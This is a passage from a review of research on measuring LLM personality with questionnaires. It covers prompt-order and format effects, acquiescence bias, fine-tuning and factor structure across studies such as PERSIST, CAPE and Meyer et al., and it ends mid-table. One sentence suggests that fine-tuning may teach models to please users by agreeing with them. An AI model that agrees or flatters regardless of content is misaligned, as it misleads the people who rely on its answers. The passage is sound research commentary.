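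The most extensive evidence for the measurement view comes from the PERSIST project. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) collected more than two million answers to the Big Five Inventory and a 27-item test of antisocial traits. They put the 71 items in 250 random orders and used 100 paraphrases of each item, which a language model wrote and two of the researchers checked. The abstract mentions 25 open models, with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The methods section lists 29 models, including two Claude models, but most comparisons cover only 23.

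The models answered one item at a time, usually with the earlier questions and answers still visible. The temperature was zero except in the tests of reasoning, so random word choice should have had little effect. Every version described the questions as a psychological evaluation, so telling the models they were being tested can't explain the differences between versions.

The main measure was the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same item. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale, which the researchers call substantial. An item that gets a 4 in nine runs out of ten and a 5 in the other has a standard deviation of 0.3. The average of nine such items has a standard deviation of 0.1 if they vary independently and 0.3 if they all move together. Large models' trait scores may therefore vary less than their answers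 to single items.

PERSIST also lacks a direct human comparison. Its charts show how much people differ from one another, but no person took the questionnaire in 250 different orders. The contrast with stable human answers relies on separate research.

Larger models gave less variable answers and had more favorable profiles, with higher openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and lower neuroticism. Tosato and colleagues point out that the extreme scores could themselves reduce the variation. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers that average 3 can have a standard deviation as high as 2, but answers that average 4.8 can't exceed about 0.87.

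Models' answers usually varied more, not less, when they wrote out their reasoning first, although they assigned a higher probability to the number they finally gave. The researchers suggest that a model finds different justifications in different runs, which lead it to different conclusions. The experiment's settings probably contributed. Both conditions used a temperature of 0.6, but a model that writes only one digit makes one random choice, while a model that reasons first makes hundreds, any of which can change the conclusion. The written reasoning then largely determines the answer, which would explain the higher probability.

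Paraphrasing and conversation history affected small and large models differently:

- In the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing added no significant variation beyond that from reordering. In the four larger ones, it did.
- Keeping earlier questions and answers visible made the smaller models' answers more variable and the larger models' answers less so.

Four models are too few to establish a general rule about size. The significance tests don't change that, because a signed-rank test on four models could never reach the reported p < .001. The tests must have treated the many items, rather than the four models, as the observations.

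Tosato and colleagues also tested whether the models' answers varied because the items made no sense for them. They rewrote the questionnaires for AI, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example. The answers varied about as much as before, which makes it hard to attribute the variation to items about human life. However, the rewritten items don't always keep the original meaning. They replaced the virtue "Is generally trusting" with a fault, "Tends to accept premises without question".

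The researchers conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behavior. Their experiments can't show this, because they never varied the architecture alone and they measured ratings rather than behavior.

### When earlier answers stay in view

In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied how conversation history affects the answers of four commercial and three open models. For each comparison, they gave each model a 120-item inventory three times with every item in a fresh prompt and three times with the whole questionnaire in one conversation. Their "total agreement rate" is the percentage of items that get the same score all three times. Subtracting it from 100 gives the percentage that changed. Lee and colleagues' measure is calculated the same way, but *CAPE* uses exact scores on the five-point scale.

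| Model | Same prompt, fresh each time | Options reordered, fresh each time | Options reordered, history visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 13.3% | 88.3% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 15.8% | 55.0% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.0% | 63.3% | 59.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 75.8% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 91.7% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.8% | 67.5% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 45.8% | 33.3% |

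Repeating the questions changed few answers or none, while reordering the options changed roughly half or more. The effect of order was large even in the biggest Llama model. Keeping the history visible reduced the changes in all seven models, most of all in GPT-4-Turbo.

This appears to conflict with PERSIST, where conversation history made small models less consistent, but the two studies' results for paraphrased items are easier to reconcile. With history visible, the share of changed answers rose from 45.0 to 49.2 percent in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but fell from 53.3 to 26.7 percent in the 70-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 36.7 percent in the largest. Larger models seem better able to use a conversation to keep their answers consistent.

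This kind of consistency may be little more than copying. Sandhan and colleagues falsified the history so that the model appeared to have chosen option C, the neutral answer, for every earlier item. The four models they tested had originally chosen C for only two or three of the 120 items. With the false history, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it for 30 to 35, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and the small Llama model chose it every time. The two GPT models still responded to what most of the statements said, while the other two just continued the pattern.

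Sandhan and colleagues gave the same models the items in three orders: random, grouped by trait, and rotating through the five traits. The GPT models' profiles stayed much the same, as people's did in earlier research. The profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and the small Llama model shifted considerably, especially when the items were grouped by trait.

However, the GPT models' profiles changed more than the others' between the fresh prompts and the continuous conversation. Each method gave a fairly consistent profile, but the two profiles differed. To compare the methods, the researchers had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo play 32 fictional characters whose personalities people had rated. Keeping the earlier conversation visible brought the scores slightly closer to the human ratings. On the researchers' alignment scale, GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 67.9 to 68.7, while answers chosen at random scored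 67.4. Because this scale barely separates GPT-3.5-Turbo's role-playing from random answers, it can't show which profile is more accurate.

### Three reasons an answer can change

People also answer differently in different circumstances, so variation alone doesn't show that a model has no traits. An answer can change for three reasons:

- **Random scatter** has no consistent direction. GPT-4-Turbo changed 15.8 percent of its answers when it received exactly the same prompt three times at temperature zero.
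- **A format effect** is a consistent shift caused by something that shouldn't matter, such as whether the options have letters or numbers.
- **A sensible response** follows a real change in the situation. A talkative person is quiet at a funeral, and a model may recommend company to a lonely person and a quiet walk to an exhausted one.

Only scatter and format effects count against a trait, and they do so differently. A simple model of a trait score is

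score = underlying level + format effect + average scatter.

If single answers vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.6, the average of nine answers has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the average of 36 has a standard deviation of 0.1. A longer test therefore reduces scatter, but it doesn't correct for a format that lowers every answer by half a point, because the average falls by half a point too. This makes format effects the more serious problem, and Gupta and colleagues found them in ChatGPT's scores.

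The comparison with people supports the trait view only when a model's answers change for sensible reasons. That may be true of models' changing choices in TRAIT's everyday situations, if those situations really call for different conduct. The comparison doesn't help when a model's neuroticism score depends on the order of the options, because people's scores seem largely unaffected by such changes.

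Some changes in scores are hard to classify as format effects. Putting twenty items in a prompt instead of one changes the layout, but it also gives the model better evidence that it is taking a personality test. Earlier answers in a conversation can be useful information too, because a respondent who has just claimed to love parties has a reason not to claim to avoid them. However, if a model chooses C because a fabricated record of earlier answers is full of Cs, that is a format effect.

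When a model is told to play a character, a change in its scores is a sensible response. In PERSIST, models told to be a Buddhist monk gave steadier answers than the default assistant, and models given a profile of schizophrenia gave less steady ones. Scattered answers may be a faithful portrayal of a disturbed character. The abstract reports more variation for "misaligned personas" as a group, but the increase for the antisocial character was not significant.

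### Whether fine-tuning steadies the answers

If prompt sensitivity were mainly caused by poor training, fine-tuning might cure it. Han and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models gave less variable answers than their base versions. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) claim more directly that fine-tuning on human writing reduces the instability that Gupta and colleagues reported.

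Researchers trained models on some 2,100 essays by people with known Big Five profiles. They gave the personality test using three prompts, modeled on earlier ones, that included instructions on which traits to have, such as high openness and low extraversion. Each trait was set to high or low, which made 32 possible profiles. The spread of answers was about 15 to 33 percent smaller after the models were trained on the essays. For GPT-3.5 on the prompt with lettered options, for instance, it fell from 1.81 to 1.30, and to 1.21 when the training also included parts of the questionnaire.

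Rajput and colleagues calculated the spread across the 32 assigned profiles, so these figures don't measure stability under rewording. A model that follows its instructions should vary a great deal across profiles, agreeing with "Love large parties" as an extravert and rejecting it as an introvert. A smaller spread could mean that the model had become steadier or that it had become worse at telling the profiles apart.

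The accuracy results don't favor fine-tuning or support the idea that it produced a well-defined personality. Guessing each trait at random would reproduce a complete profile once in 32 attempts on average. The best result in the study was three out of 32, and one model had reached that before training on the essays. The comparison is also weak evidence about base models, because GPT-3.5 was already a finished chatbot. "Pre-trained" in the results means only that a model had not yet been trained on the essays.

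A better experiment would give a base model and its fine-tuned version the same items in many equivalent formats, then measure how much the answer to each item changed. Researchers would also need to repeat each prompt unchanged to separate the effects of format from random variation.

### A profile that survives the format

Two studies using different procedures found that agreeableness and conscientiousness rose with model size in the Qwen 2.5 family. Schelb, Borin and colleagues (2025), in *R.U.Psycho?*, gave the models the Big Five Inventory, assigned each one personas with different names, required answers in a structured data format and used a temperature of 1. Tosato and colleagues used a plain prompt at temperature zero and asked for a single digit. The two studies would be unlikely to find the same trend if scores depended only on format, as the strongest version of the measurement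 view holds.

Other researchers have also reported steady profiles, and *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) describes a literature still divided between such findings and evidence of measurement problems. The findings may differ partly because the studies tested different models. Gupta and colleagues tested models from 2023, and PERSIST used its two Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, only in the reasoning experiment. Strong format effects in small or old models don't establish that the largest current chatbots have them.

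A decisive test would vary the format for one such chatbot in many ways at once, using lettered and numbered options, both directions of the scale, different item orders, several paraphrases, and prompts with and without history. It would keep the role and the apparent purpose of the test the same, so that a sensible response to a new situation wouldn't be mistaken for a format effect. If every trait stayed on the same side of the midpoint and moved by less than, say, half a human standard deviation, the claim that no single profile exists would be wrong for that model. Reverse-keying half the items for each trait would prevent a lean toward one end of the scale from producing this result.

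The outcome could also be mixed. Suppose a chatbot's neuroticism score stayed below 3 across a hundred formats, ranging from 1.6 to 2.7. Researchers could call its answers calm and ask where the calm came from. But they couldn't say the chatbot was calmer than another that scored 2.2 with a different prompt in a different study.

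## Answers that lean one way whatever the statement says

Someone who agrees with both "Start conversations" and "Don't talk a lot" has revealed little about their extraversion. In 2023, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* reported that language models often agree with opposite statements like these. It compared the answers of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on the 50-item IPIP inventory with those of about a million people. The researchers flipped the answers to reverse-keyed items, then subtracted each respondent's average on those items from their average on the forward-keyed ones. The difference should be near zero for a respondent who answers by content, and it averaged close to zero for people. In the paper's 2024 version, it was 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models. About one person in nine leans toward agreement as much as GPT-4 did,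 but very few lean as much as the other two.

A model has a response bias when it tends to agree, disagree, or choose one labeled option regardless of a statement's content. Unlike the format effects described earlier, this bias can distort comparisons even when every model gets the same questions in the same layout. Meyer and colleagues, whose study of 56 models is the most thorough recent case for the measurement view, argue that such biases account for most of the differences between models' scores.

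### Separating the trait from the lean

Meyer and colleagues describe a single answer as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + error,

where

- x is the answer as given, before any flipping;
- m is the middle of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5;
- k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one;
- θ (theta) is the respondent's level of the trait, on the same scale as the answers;
- b is the response bias, a lean that is the same for every item;
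- error is the scatter of individual answers.

Over many items the errors roughly cancel. The forward-keyed answers then average F = θ + b, and the reverse-keyed answers average R = 2m − θ + b. The trait enters the two averages with opposite signs, while the bias raises or lowers both. Subtracting one average from the other therefore removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

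b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model's answers to agreeableness items, on a 1-to-5 scale, average 4.2 when agreement counts toward the trait and 3.4 when it counts against it. The trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2, or 3.4, and the bias is (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3, or 0.8. This model is slightly agreeable and has a strong tendency to agree with statements. It would look very agreeable on a test with only forward-keyed items, where it would score 4.2, and rather disagreeable on a test with only reverse-keyed items, where it would score 6 − 3.4, or 2.6.

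If p is the share of reverse-keyed items, the reported score is θ + (1 − 2p) × b. For the same model, that gives:

| Share of reverse-keyed items | Reported score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.2 |
| 25% | 3.8 |
| 40% | 3.56 |
| 50% | 3.4 |
| 100% | 2.6 |

A test's score equals the trait estimate only if the test has equal numbers of both kinds of item. Meyer and colleagues call the share of items on which trait and bias push the answer in opposite directions "response orthogonality", and they recommend tests where that share is half. On less balanced tests, a researcher could make a model look more or less agreeable just by choosing the items. A tendency to answer "yes" may also have contributed to the high neuroticism that Fedorinina and colleagues found with the Eysenck questionnaire, if agreeing counts toward neuroticism on most of its items.

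In the 300-item inventory that Meyer and colleagues used, 40 to 60 percent of each trait's items are reverse-keyed, so at most a fifth of the bias reaches the trait score. Since the bias, b, can't exceed 2 on a five-point scale, it can move these scores by at most 0.4 points in either direction. Gupta and colleagues, who also used a 300-item inventory, found that ChatGPT's scores changed by up to two points with the format. If they used the same inventory, a simple lean can't explain changes that large unless they failed to flip some reverse-keyed answers when scoring.

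### What differs between 56 models

Forty-six of the 56 models were open, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. The models took the 300-item personality inventory and 24 measures of risk-taking, a total of 29 instruments if the inventory's five trait scales are counted separately. The risk measures included questionnaires about impulsiveness and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. The researchers also had inventory answers from 20,993 people and risk answers from another 1,507.

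The correlation between the two averages, F and R, across respondents helps show what makes respondents differ. In people it is strongly negative, because those who agree more with "Start conversations" tend to agree less with "Don't talk a lot". Among the models it was positive, meaning that models that agreed more with one kind of statement also tended to agree more with its opposite.

If trait and bias vary independently, the correlation ρ gives the share of the variation that comes from bias:

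share due to bias = (1 + ρ)/2

Bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, but only 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people. These shares correspond to correlations of about .62 to .80 in models and −.82 to −.68 in people, on a scale where −1 means that respondents differ only in the trait and +1 means that they differ only in bias. The percentages leave out the scatter of single answers. Any scatter left in the averages would have pulled them toward 50 percent, so the true contrast could be slightly larger.

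The same bias can make a test look reliable. When all items are keyed in the same direction, respondents who tend to agree give high answers throughout, and those who tend to disagree give low ones. Answers to different items therefore correlate across respondents, as they would if the items measured a trait. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers had an average inter-item correlation of .61, and Cronbach's alpha was between .85 and .96. As the share of reverse-keyed items approached half, the correlations fell to around zero. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated with consistency at −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people, whose answers stayed consistent on balanced tests.

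On one risk task, alpha was as low as −0.52, a value that strong bias can produce. Ten items, five keyed each way, form 20 same-keyed pairs and 25 opposite-keyed pairs. After the reverse-keyed items are flipped, bias makes the same-keyed pairs correlate positively and the opposite-keyed pairs negatively. Because there are more opposite-keyed pairs, the average correlation can fall below zero, which makes alpha negative.

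The −0.95 figure is weaker evidence about personality tests than about tests of risk-taking. All five personality scales are near the balanced end, so the comparison with unbalanced instruments depends on the risk measures. The models' answers also leaned less to one side on personality items than on risk items. The positive correlation between answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items is better evidence about personality tests.

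### Prompt format, size and negation

The bias could have come from one particular prompt, so Meyer and colleagues varied their main setup, which presented each item in a new chat. They kept earlier items visible, read the answers from the model's probabilities or reversed the order of the options. Some versions showed the models real people's earlier answers. In all ten conditions, consistency fell as reverse-keyed items increased, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.95.

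Small models didn't cause the pattern either. The researchers split the panel at 7.5 billion parameters, the median size, and the correlations for the two halves never differed by more than 0.09.

Negation was another possible cause, because reverse-keyed items often contain words such as "don't", which models handle unreliably. A model that missed the "don't" in "Don't talk a lot" would agree with it for the same reason that it agreed with "Start conversations". However, answers to the impulsiveness questionnaire still fitted the pattern, even though only one of its 30 items contains explicit negation. Dropping the negated reverse-keyed items from the personality inventory also changed the correlations between forward and reverse answers by no more than 0.08.

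The proprietary models leaned less than the open ones. Meyer and colleagues averaged the size of each model's lean across several scales. The mean was 0.23 for the proprietary models and 0.48 for the open ones, and individual models ranged from 0.15 to 0.99. These values appear to be fractions of the largest possible lean. More capable models generally leaned less, but forward-only and reverse-only profiles still differed substantially within both Claude Opus and GPT-5.4. The researchers ran only the main prompt condition on proprietary models, so their checks on prompt format don't cover the chatbots that most people use. They also consider ten proprietary models too few for standard significance tests.

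Their comparison with human profiles is not quite like for like, because they calculated the human lean of 0.09 from the average answers of the whole human sample. In that average, one person's lean toward agreement would largely cancel another's toward disagreement. The models also leaned in both directions, so averaging their answers might make them look fairly steady too. The earlier comparison of GPT-4 is fairer in this respect because it used individual people, about a ninth of whom leaned as much as GPT-4 did. The 81 to 90 percent figure doesn't have this problem, because Meyer and colleagues calculated it from individual respondents in both groups.

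### Where the lean might come from

Psychologists call a tendency to agree regardless of content acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) illustrates it with the question "Is the weather good?", which can get a different response from "Is the weather good or bad?" because the first wording encourages a yes. Fine-tuning seems a plausible cause, because it can teach a model to please its users, and agreeing with them is one way to do that.

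Meyer and colleagues doubt that acquiescence from fine-tuning explains their results. It would have made all the models lean toward agreement, but some leaned toward disagreement. Each model's bias was also fairly stable in direction and size across similar instruments, so it wasn't random noise. The bias was less stable between questionnaires and choice tasks.

Because some models lean one way and some the other, fine-tuning can't always push answers in the same direction. It could still cause the bias, since developers use different example replies and rewards. One company's training might favor agreement or the first option while another's favors the opposite. Measuring b in a base model and in its fine-tuned version would test directly whether fine-tuning is the cause. Meyer and colleagues tested no base models, but they recommend doing so in future work.

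They also suggest that pretraining may play a part. The models' answers leaned less to one side on personality questions than on risk questions, perhaps because the training text contains more personality tests and discussions of how people answer them. A model could then answer a familiar inventory more coherently because it had learned how the answers fit together. That would reduce the measured bias, but we would learn nothing new about the model's character.

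Researchers may be able to remove some of the lean by reversing the answer options on half the items, as Meyer and colleagues propose. Reversing them on every item didn't work. With half reversed, a model that favors the first option or the number 5 would be agreeing half the time and disagreeing the other half, so the effect would cancel. If the model favors agreement itself, however it is labeled, the change wouldn't help and the test would still need opposite statements. Nobody has tried this yet, but the result would also help show what models favor.

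### A profile that every model shares

Meyer and colleagues conclude that models' apparent profiles are artifacts of the tests, "not properties of the models themselves". Their evidence is strong against claims that one model is more agreeable than another. But models are supposed to share the usual pleasant profile, so a breakdown of the differences between them can't rule it out.

Three invented models show why. Their unflipped answers to a balanced agreeableness test average as follows:

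| Model | Forward-keyed answers | Reverse-keyed answers | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 1.3 | 4.1 | −0.6 |
| B | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| C | 4.7 | 2.5 | 4.1 | +0.6 |

The forward and reverse averages correlate at about .85, so bias accounts for 92 percent of the variation between the models. That is slightly more than Meyer and colleagues found, yet all three models are clearly agreeable. Lowering every trait estimate by one point, with the biases unchanged, would make the models neutral or slightly disagreeable, and bias would still account for 92 percent of the variation. Variance measures how far respondents are from their average, so it doesn't depend on where that average is.

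Low consistency does not show that models lack a trait. If all the models are about equally agreeable, there is little variation for the items to measure, and alpha on a balanced test will be near zero even if every model is very agreeable.

The percentage due to bias can also be high either because biases are large or because traits vary little. If people's traits have a standard deviation of 0.6 and their biases one of 0.2, bias accounts for 0.04 out of 0.40, or 10 percent of the variance. If a group of models has the same spread of biases but its traits have a standard deviation of only 0.08, bias accounts for 86 percent, although the models lean no more than people do. The models in the study probably do lean more than most people, but part of the contrast could arise because the models are so alike. Zierahn and colleagues also found little variation between models.

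Meyer and colleagues argue that social desirability, the tendency to give flattering answers, would appear as variation in traits, since agreeableness is desirable and neuroticism isn't, and they found little such variation. But the tendency would produce variation only if some models gave more flattering answers than others. If fine-tuning had taught every model the same flattering self-description, the average trait scores would be more desirable and the variation would hardly change. So the 81 to 90 percent figure is compatible with the fine-tuning and ideal-assistant views of the usual profile.

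One of Meyer and colleagues' findings challenges the profiles of individual models. If a model scores differently on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, a high score on an unbalanced test may be largely bias. But on a test with mostly forward-keyed items, a tendency to agree would raise neuroticism along with the other four traits, while the usual profile combines high agreeableness with low neuroticism. Bias could exaggerate or hide parts of that pattern, but a uniform tendency to agree or disagree couldn't produce all of it on similarly keyed scales.

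Meyer and colleagues themselves warn against concluding too soon that models have no dispositions. They note that fine-tuning may have instilled some tendencies and that questionnaires written for people may be unable to detect others.

### Reading the average

Averaging the trait estimates across models would be a better check for a shared profile. Meyer and colleagues have made the cleaned data for this public. If the average is well above 3 for agreeableness and well below 3 for neuroticism, the pleasant profile remains after the correction for bias. If the averages are near 3, the result is harder to interpret, because strong bias also pushes trait estimates toward the middle.

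This is because F and R both have to be between 1 and 5 on a five-point scale. The size of the bias and the distance of the trait estimate from 3 can therefore add up to no more than 2. A model that answers 5 to everything has a bias of 2 and a trait estimate of 3, but that doesn't mean it has a moderate personality. A model with a bias of 1.5 must have a trait estimate between 2.5 and 3.5, however it behaves in conversation.

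That makes the choice of models important. Most of the 56 were open models, half had no more than about 7.5 billion parameters, and the open models leaned about twice as much as the proprietary ones. The models with the strongest leans would pull an equally weighted average toward 3. Tosato and colleagues also found more favorable profiles in larger models. Studies of commercial chatbots could therefore report a more favorable average than this panel does, and both could be right about the models they tested. Averaging only the models with small biases would be more informative about widely used chatbots.

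Presenting one item at a time could also make the average less desirable, as Salecha and colleagues found with GPT-4. A growing tendency to agree can't fully explain why its scores became more desirable when it was given more items together. When every item was reverse-keyed, that tendency would have made GPT-4 look less open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable, but its scores still became more desirable on average.

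A newer study suggests that models can keep the pleasant profile even when each item is sent in a separate prompt. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested nine deployed models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They used the 50-item IPIP inventory and six other questionnaires, in Chinese and English, and sent each item as a separate request with no history. On average, the models still scored above the midpoint for openness, emotional stability, conscientiousness and agreeableness. Their scores on these four traits were generally higher and less spread out than those of 603,322 people who had taken the same inventory. The models' extraversion scores overlapped most with the human scores.

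The other questionnaires make a simple lean an unlikely explanation. The models endorsed fairness and concern about harm, and they rejected statements expressing sadistic impulses, support for social dominance and excuses for immoral conduct. A general tendency to agree or disagree would have pushed both sets of answers in the same direction. To accept one group of statements and reject the other, a model has to respond to what they mean. It could still be giving the answers an ideal assistant would give, and correcting for a lean can't rule that out.

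The prompts in the two studies are less clearly comparable. Shao and colleagues told the models about the testing task and how to apply human items to an AI, and they included details of the questionnaire in each request. Although their models received one item at a time, they had plenty of evidence that they were taking a personality test, as GPT-4 did when Salecha and colleagues announced a Big Five survey. Meyer and colleagues asked the model to act as a respondent and return one of the permitted answers, which may have made it less likely to answer in its usual character. The different panels could plausibly explain the different averages, but so could the different instructions.

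Unanswered items make the pleasant average somewhat less certain. In Shao and colleagues' study, 17.8 percent of answers to the 50-item inventory were still missing after up to five attempts, as were 27.4 percent of answers to the emotional stability items. The researchers averaged the remaining items, so if a model skipped mainly items about distress, or mainly items keyed in one direction, its score might not represent the whole scale.

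They also found that a model could be identified from its answers. A classifier trained on only the item scores from four rounds of testing named the right model in the fifth round 81 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. The differences between models are therefore repeatable, but they may not be differences in personality. A stable habit of choosing 4 instead of 2 would also help the classifier, and Meyer and colleagues found that such habits are fairly stable.

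A study could separate what models share from how they differ, both in general and on particular items. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for individual differences without using questionnaire items. As Meyer and colleagues describe it, the models judged more than 100,000 words, and the analysis divided the variation in their judgments into consensus, each model's general lean in one direction, and its particular responses to particular words. In a similar personality study, a calm manner that every model had would appear as consensus, while one model's unusual calm about only certain situations would appear in its particular responses.

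## Whether the scores form five traits and tell models apart

A stable habit of choosing 4 can make a model recognizable without being evidence of its character. Before psychologists accept a score as a measurement of a trait, they also want answers to group into the traits the test is supposed to measure and scores to separate one respondent from another. Researchers have checked both in language models, and their results conflict.

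The results conflict partly because studies use different respondents. A five-trait pattern found among invented people played by one model may not exist among different models.

### What five traits would look like

Factor analysis treats each answer as a mixture of a few underlying traits. For standardized answers,

answer = λ₁ × trait 1 + λ₂ × trait 2 + … + λ₅ × trait 5 + error,

where each λ (lambda) is a loading, which measures how strongly the item reflects that trait. If the Big Five underlie the answers, each item should have a large loading on its own trait and loadings near zero on the other four. Psychologists call this pattern simple structure. These invented loadings show it for two traits:

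| Item | Extraversion | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| Start conversations | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Don't talk a lot | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Like order | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Follow a schedule | 0.0 | 0.7 |

If the traits are independent, multiplying two items' loadings on each trait and adding the products gives the correlation between the items. "Start conversations" should therefore correlate at −.49 with "Don't talk a lot" and at zero with "Like order". Differences in how readily respondents agree with every item would raise all these correlations.

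In an exploratory analysis, software finds the loadings that best fit the data. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher first sets the loadings on unintended traits to zero, then checks how well the remaining loadings reproduce the correlations. Researchers often measure this match with the comparative fit index (CFI), which has a maximum of 1, and psychologists usually want at least 0.95.

Comparing two groups also requires measurement invariance, meaning that the items relate to the trait in the same way in both. If agreeing with "Worry about things" reflects anxiety in people but in chatbots reflects a willingness to claim feelings, a person and a chatbot could both score 4 for different reasons.

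### 1,250 invented respondents

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, made the most thorough case that scores can behave like trait measurements. They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Each model answered as 1,250 profiles, one for each combination of 50 short biographies, five ways of introducing an item and five versions of the answer scale. In one biography, the speaker likes mushroom ravioli, has never met their father and works in an animal shelter. The prompt told the model to answer in a way that matched the biography. The researchers presented each item in a separate prompt and recorded the option the model gave the highest probability.

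Each profile completed a 300-item IPIP inventory, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and 11 scales for related matters such as mood, aggression and creativity. The researchers first checked reliability with Cronbach's alpha and two similar coefficients. They then checked convergent validity: the two inventories' extraversion scores, for example, should correlate strongly. For discriminant validity, that correlation also had to exceed extraversion's correlations with the other four traits by at least .40 on average. The table shows some of the results. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

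| Model | Alpha, lowest and highest trait | Same trait, two inventories | Gap over different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | −.55 to .67 | .05 | −.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B (tuned) | .84 to .96 | .87 | .41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B (tuned) | .95 to .98 | .90 | .51 |
| Llama 2 13B (base) | .00 to .07 | −.01 | −.05 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B (tuned) | .87 to .93 | .82 | .29 |
| GPT-4o (tuned) | .95 to .97 | .90 | .48 |

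All the base models failed, and among the tuned models the larger ones generally did better. The tuned models' scores also correlated with the 11 other scales much as human scores do. When Flan-PaLM 540B answered as different people, for example, those who scored higher on conscientiousness also scored higher on valuing achievement (a correlation of .74) and conformity (.73).

The base version of PaLM gave nearly the same scores whichever person it was asked to simulate. On each trait of the shorter inventory, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were identical, so at least half of the 1,250 profiles had the same score. McDonald's omega, a reliability coefficient, was nonetheless above .99 for this model's answers, so a researcher who calculated only omega would have rated their reliability excellent.

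The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. It claims reliable and valid measurement only for "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations".

### Measuring the actor or the part

These results are a problem for the strongest form of the measurement view. The wording and the answer scale varied across the profiles, yet alpha stayed high in the best models. A general tendency to agree is unlikely to be the cause, because it lowers alpha on a nearly balanced inventory like this one. Something in the content of the items and biographies must have made the answers consistent.

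But the coherence is a property of the people the models were playing, as it was when GPT-4 answered for a simulated population. High reliability in this design therefore favors the pretraining view, in which a model has learned which traits and habits go together, but it is little evidence about the model's own character.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) offers further evidence that the coherence comes from the personas. When models played personas, average alphas for the five traits were between .79 and .86, about the human level. When parameter settings were varied over a grid instead, GPT-4o Mini gave almost the same answer to each item every time, and its alphas were near zero.

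The difference between base and tuned models is harder to interpret. To play the animal-shelter worker, a model has to follow an instruction, which base models do badly. The Llama 2 base models might have been unable to portray a coherent person, or they might not have treated the prompt as a task. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the abilities behind instruction following and language understanding also help a model emulate personality. Fine-tuning could therefore make a model better at showing what it learned about people in pretraining, without giving it a personality.

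The effective sample is also smaller than 1,250 observations, because 25 profiles share each biography. Even with only 50 independent respondents, a correlation of .90 would be strong, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about .83 to .94. But small differences between models are less certain than they would be with 1,250 independent observations.

The average scores may be more informative about the model than the correlations are. Most of the biographies don't specify the speaker's temperament, so the model has to supply it. The tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral gave these people higher scores on the four favorable traits and lower neuroticism than the base versions did. That fits the fine-tuning view, but it could also mean that the assistant's pleasant manner carries over into other roles. Some changes in the averages also depended on the test. As Flan-PaLM grew from 8 to 540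 billion parameters, its median agreeableness rose from 3.33 to 3.89 on the short inventory, while its scores on the long one changed less.

Serapio-García and colleagues also compared the models' test scores with their writing. They added trait adjectives to the biographies at nine levels, from "extremely" low to "extremely" high, and had four models write social media posts as the people described. Software estimated the writer's traits from each set of posts. These estimates correlated with the test scores at .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people.

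The comparison with people favors the models for two reasons. The same adjectives were in the prompts for the test and for the posts, so a model that followed its instructions would produce matching results. The prompts also covered the whole range of each trait, whereas most people are in the middle, and a wider spread makes correlations larger. If people's traits varied twice as much and the noise stayed the same, a correlation of .38 would become about .63. The experiment shows that large models keep an assigned character across tasks. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), Serapio-García himself warned that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and then behave aggressively in real tasks.

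### Three models without the five groups

Serapio-García and colleagues left conventional factor analysis out of their main tests, partly because they thought repeating the same biographies with different instructions doesn't create enough random variation between individuals. The same concern applies to their other correlations, because those come from the same profiles.

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr and his co-workers tested the five-trait structure directly by giving the 60-item BFI-2 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, each playing 100 people from the same collection of short biographies. In human answers, the loadings form five clear blocks of twelve items. None of the three models produced these blocks, whether the items came in separate prompts or in one conversation. GPT-4 came closest, with some separation between forward-keyed and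 reverse-keyed items.

The next table gives the results when earlier answers stayed visible. The last three columns are CFI values. For the first two, the researchers analyzed each trait separately, as either a single factor or three narrower facets, and averaged the results. The last column is for all five traits together.

| Respondents | Alpha | Single factor | Three facets | All five traits |
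|---|---|---|---|---|
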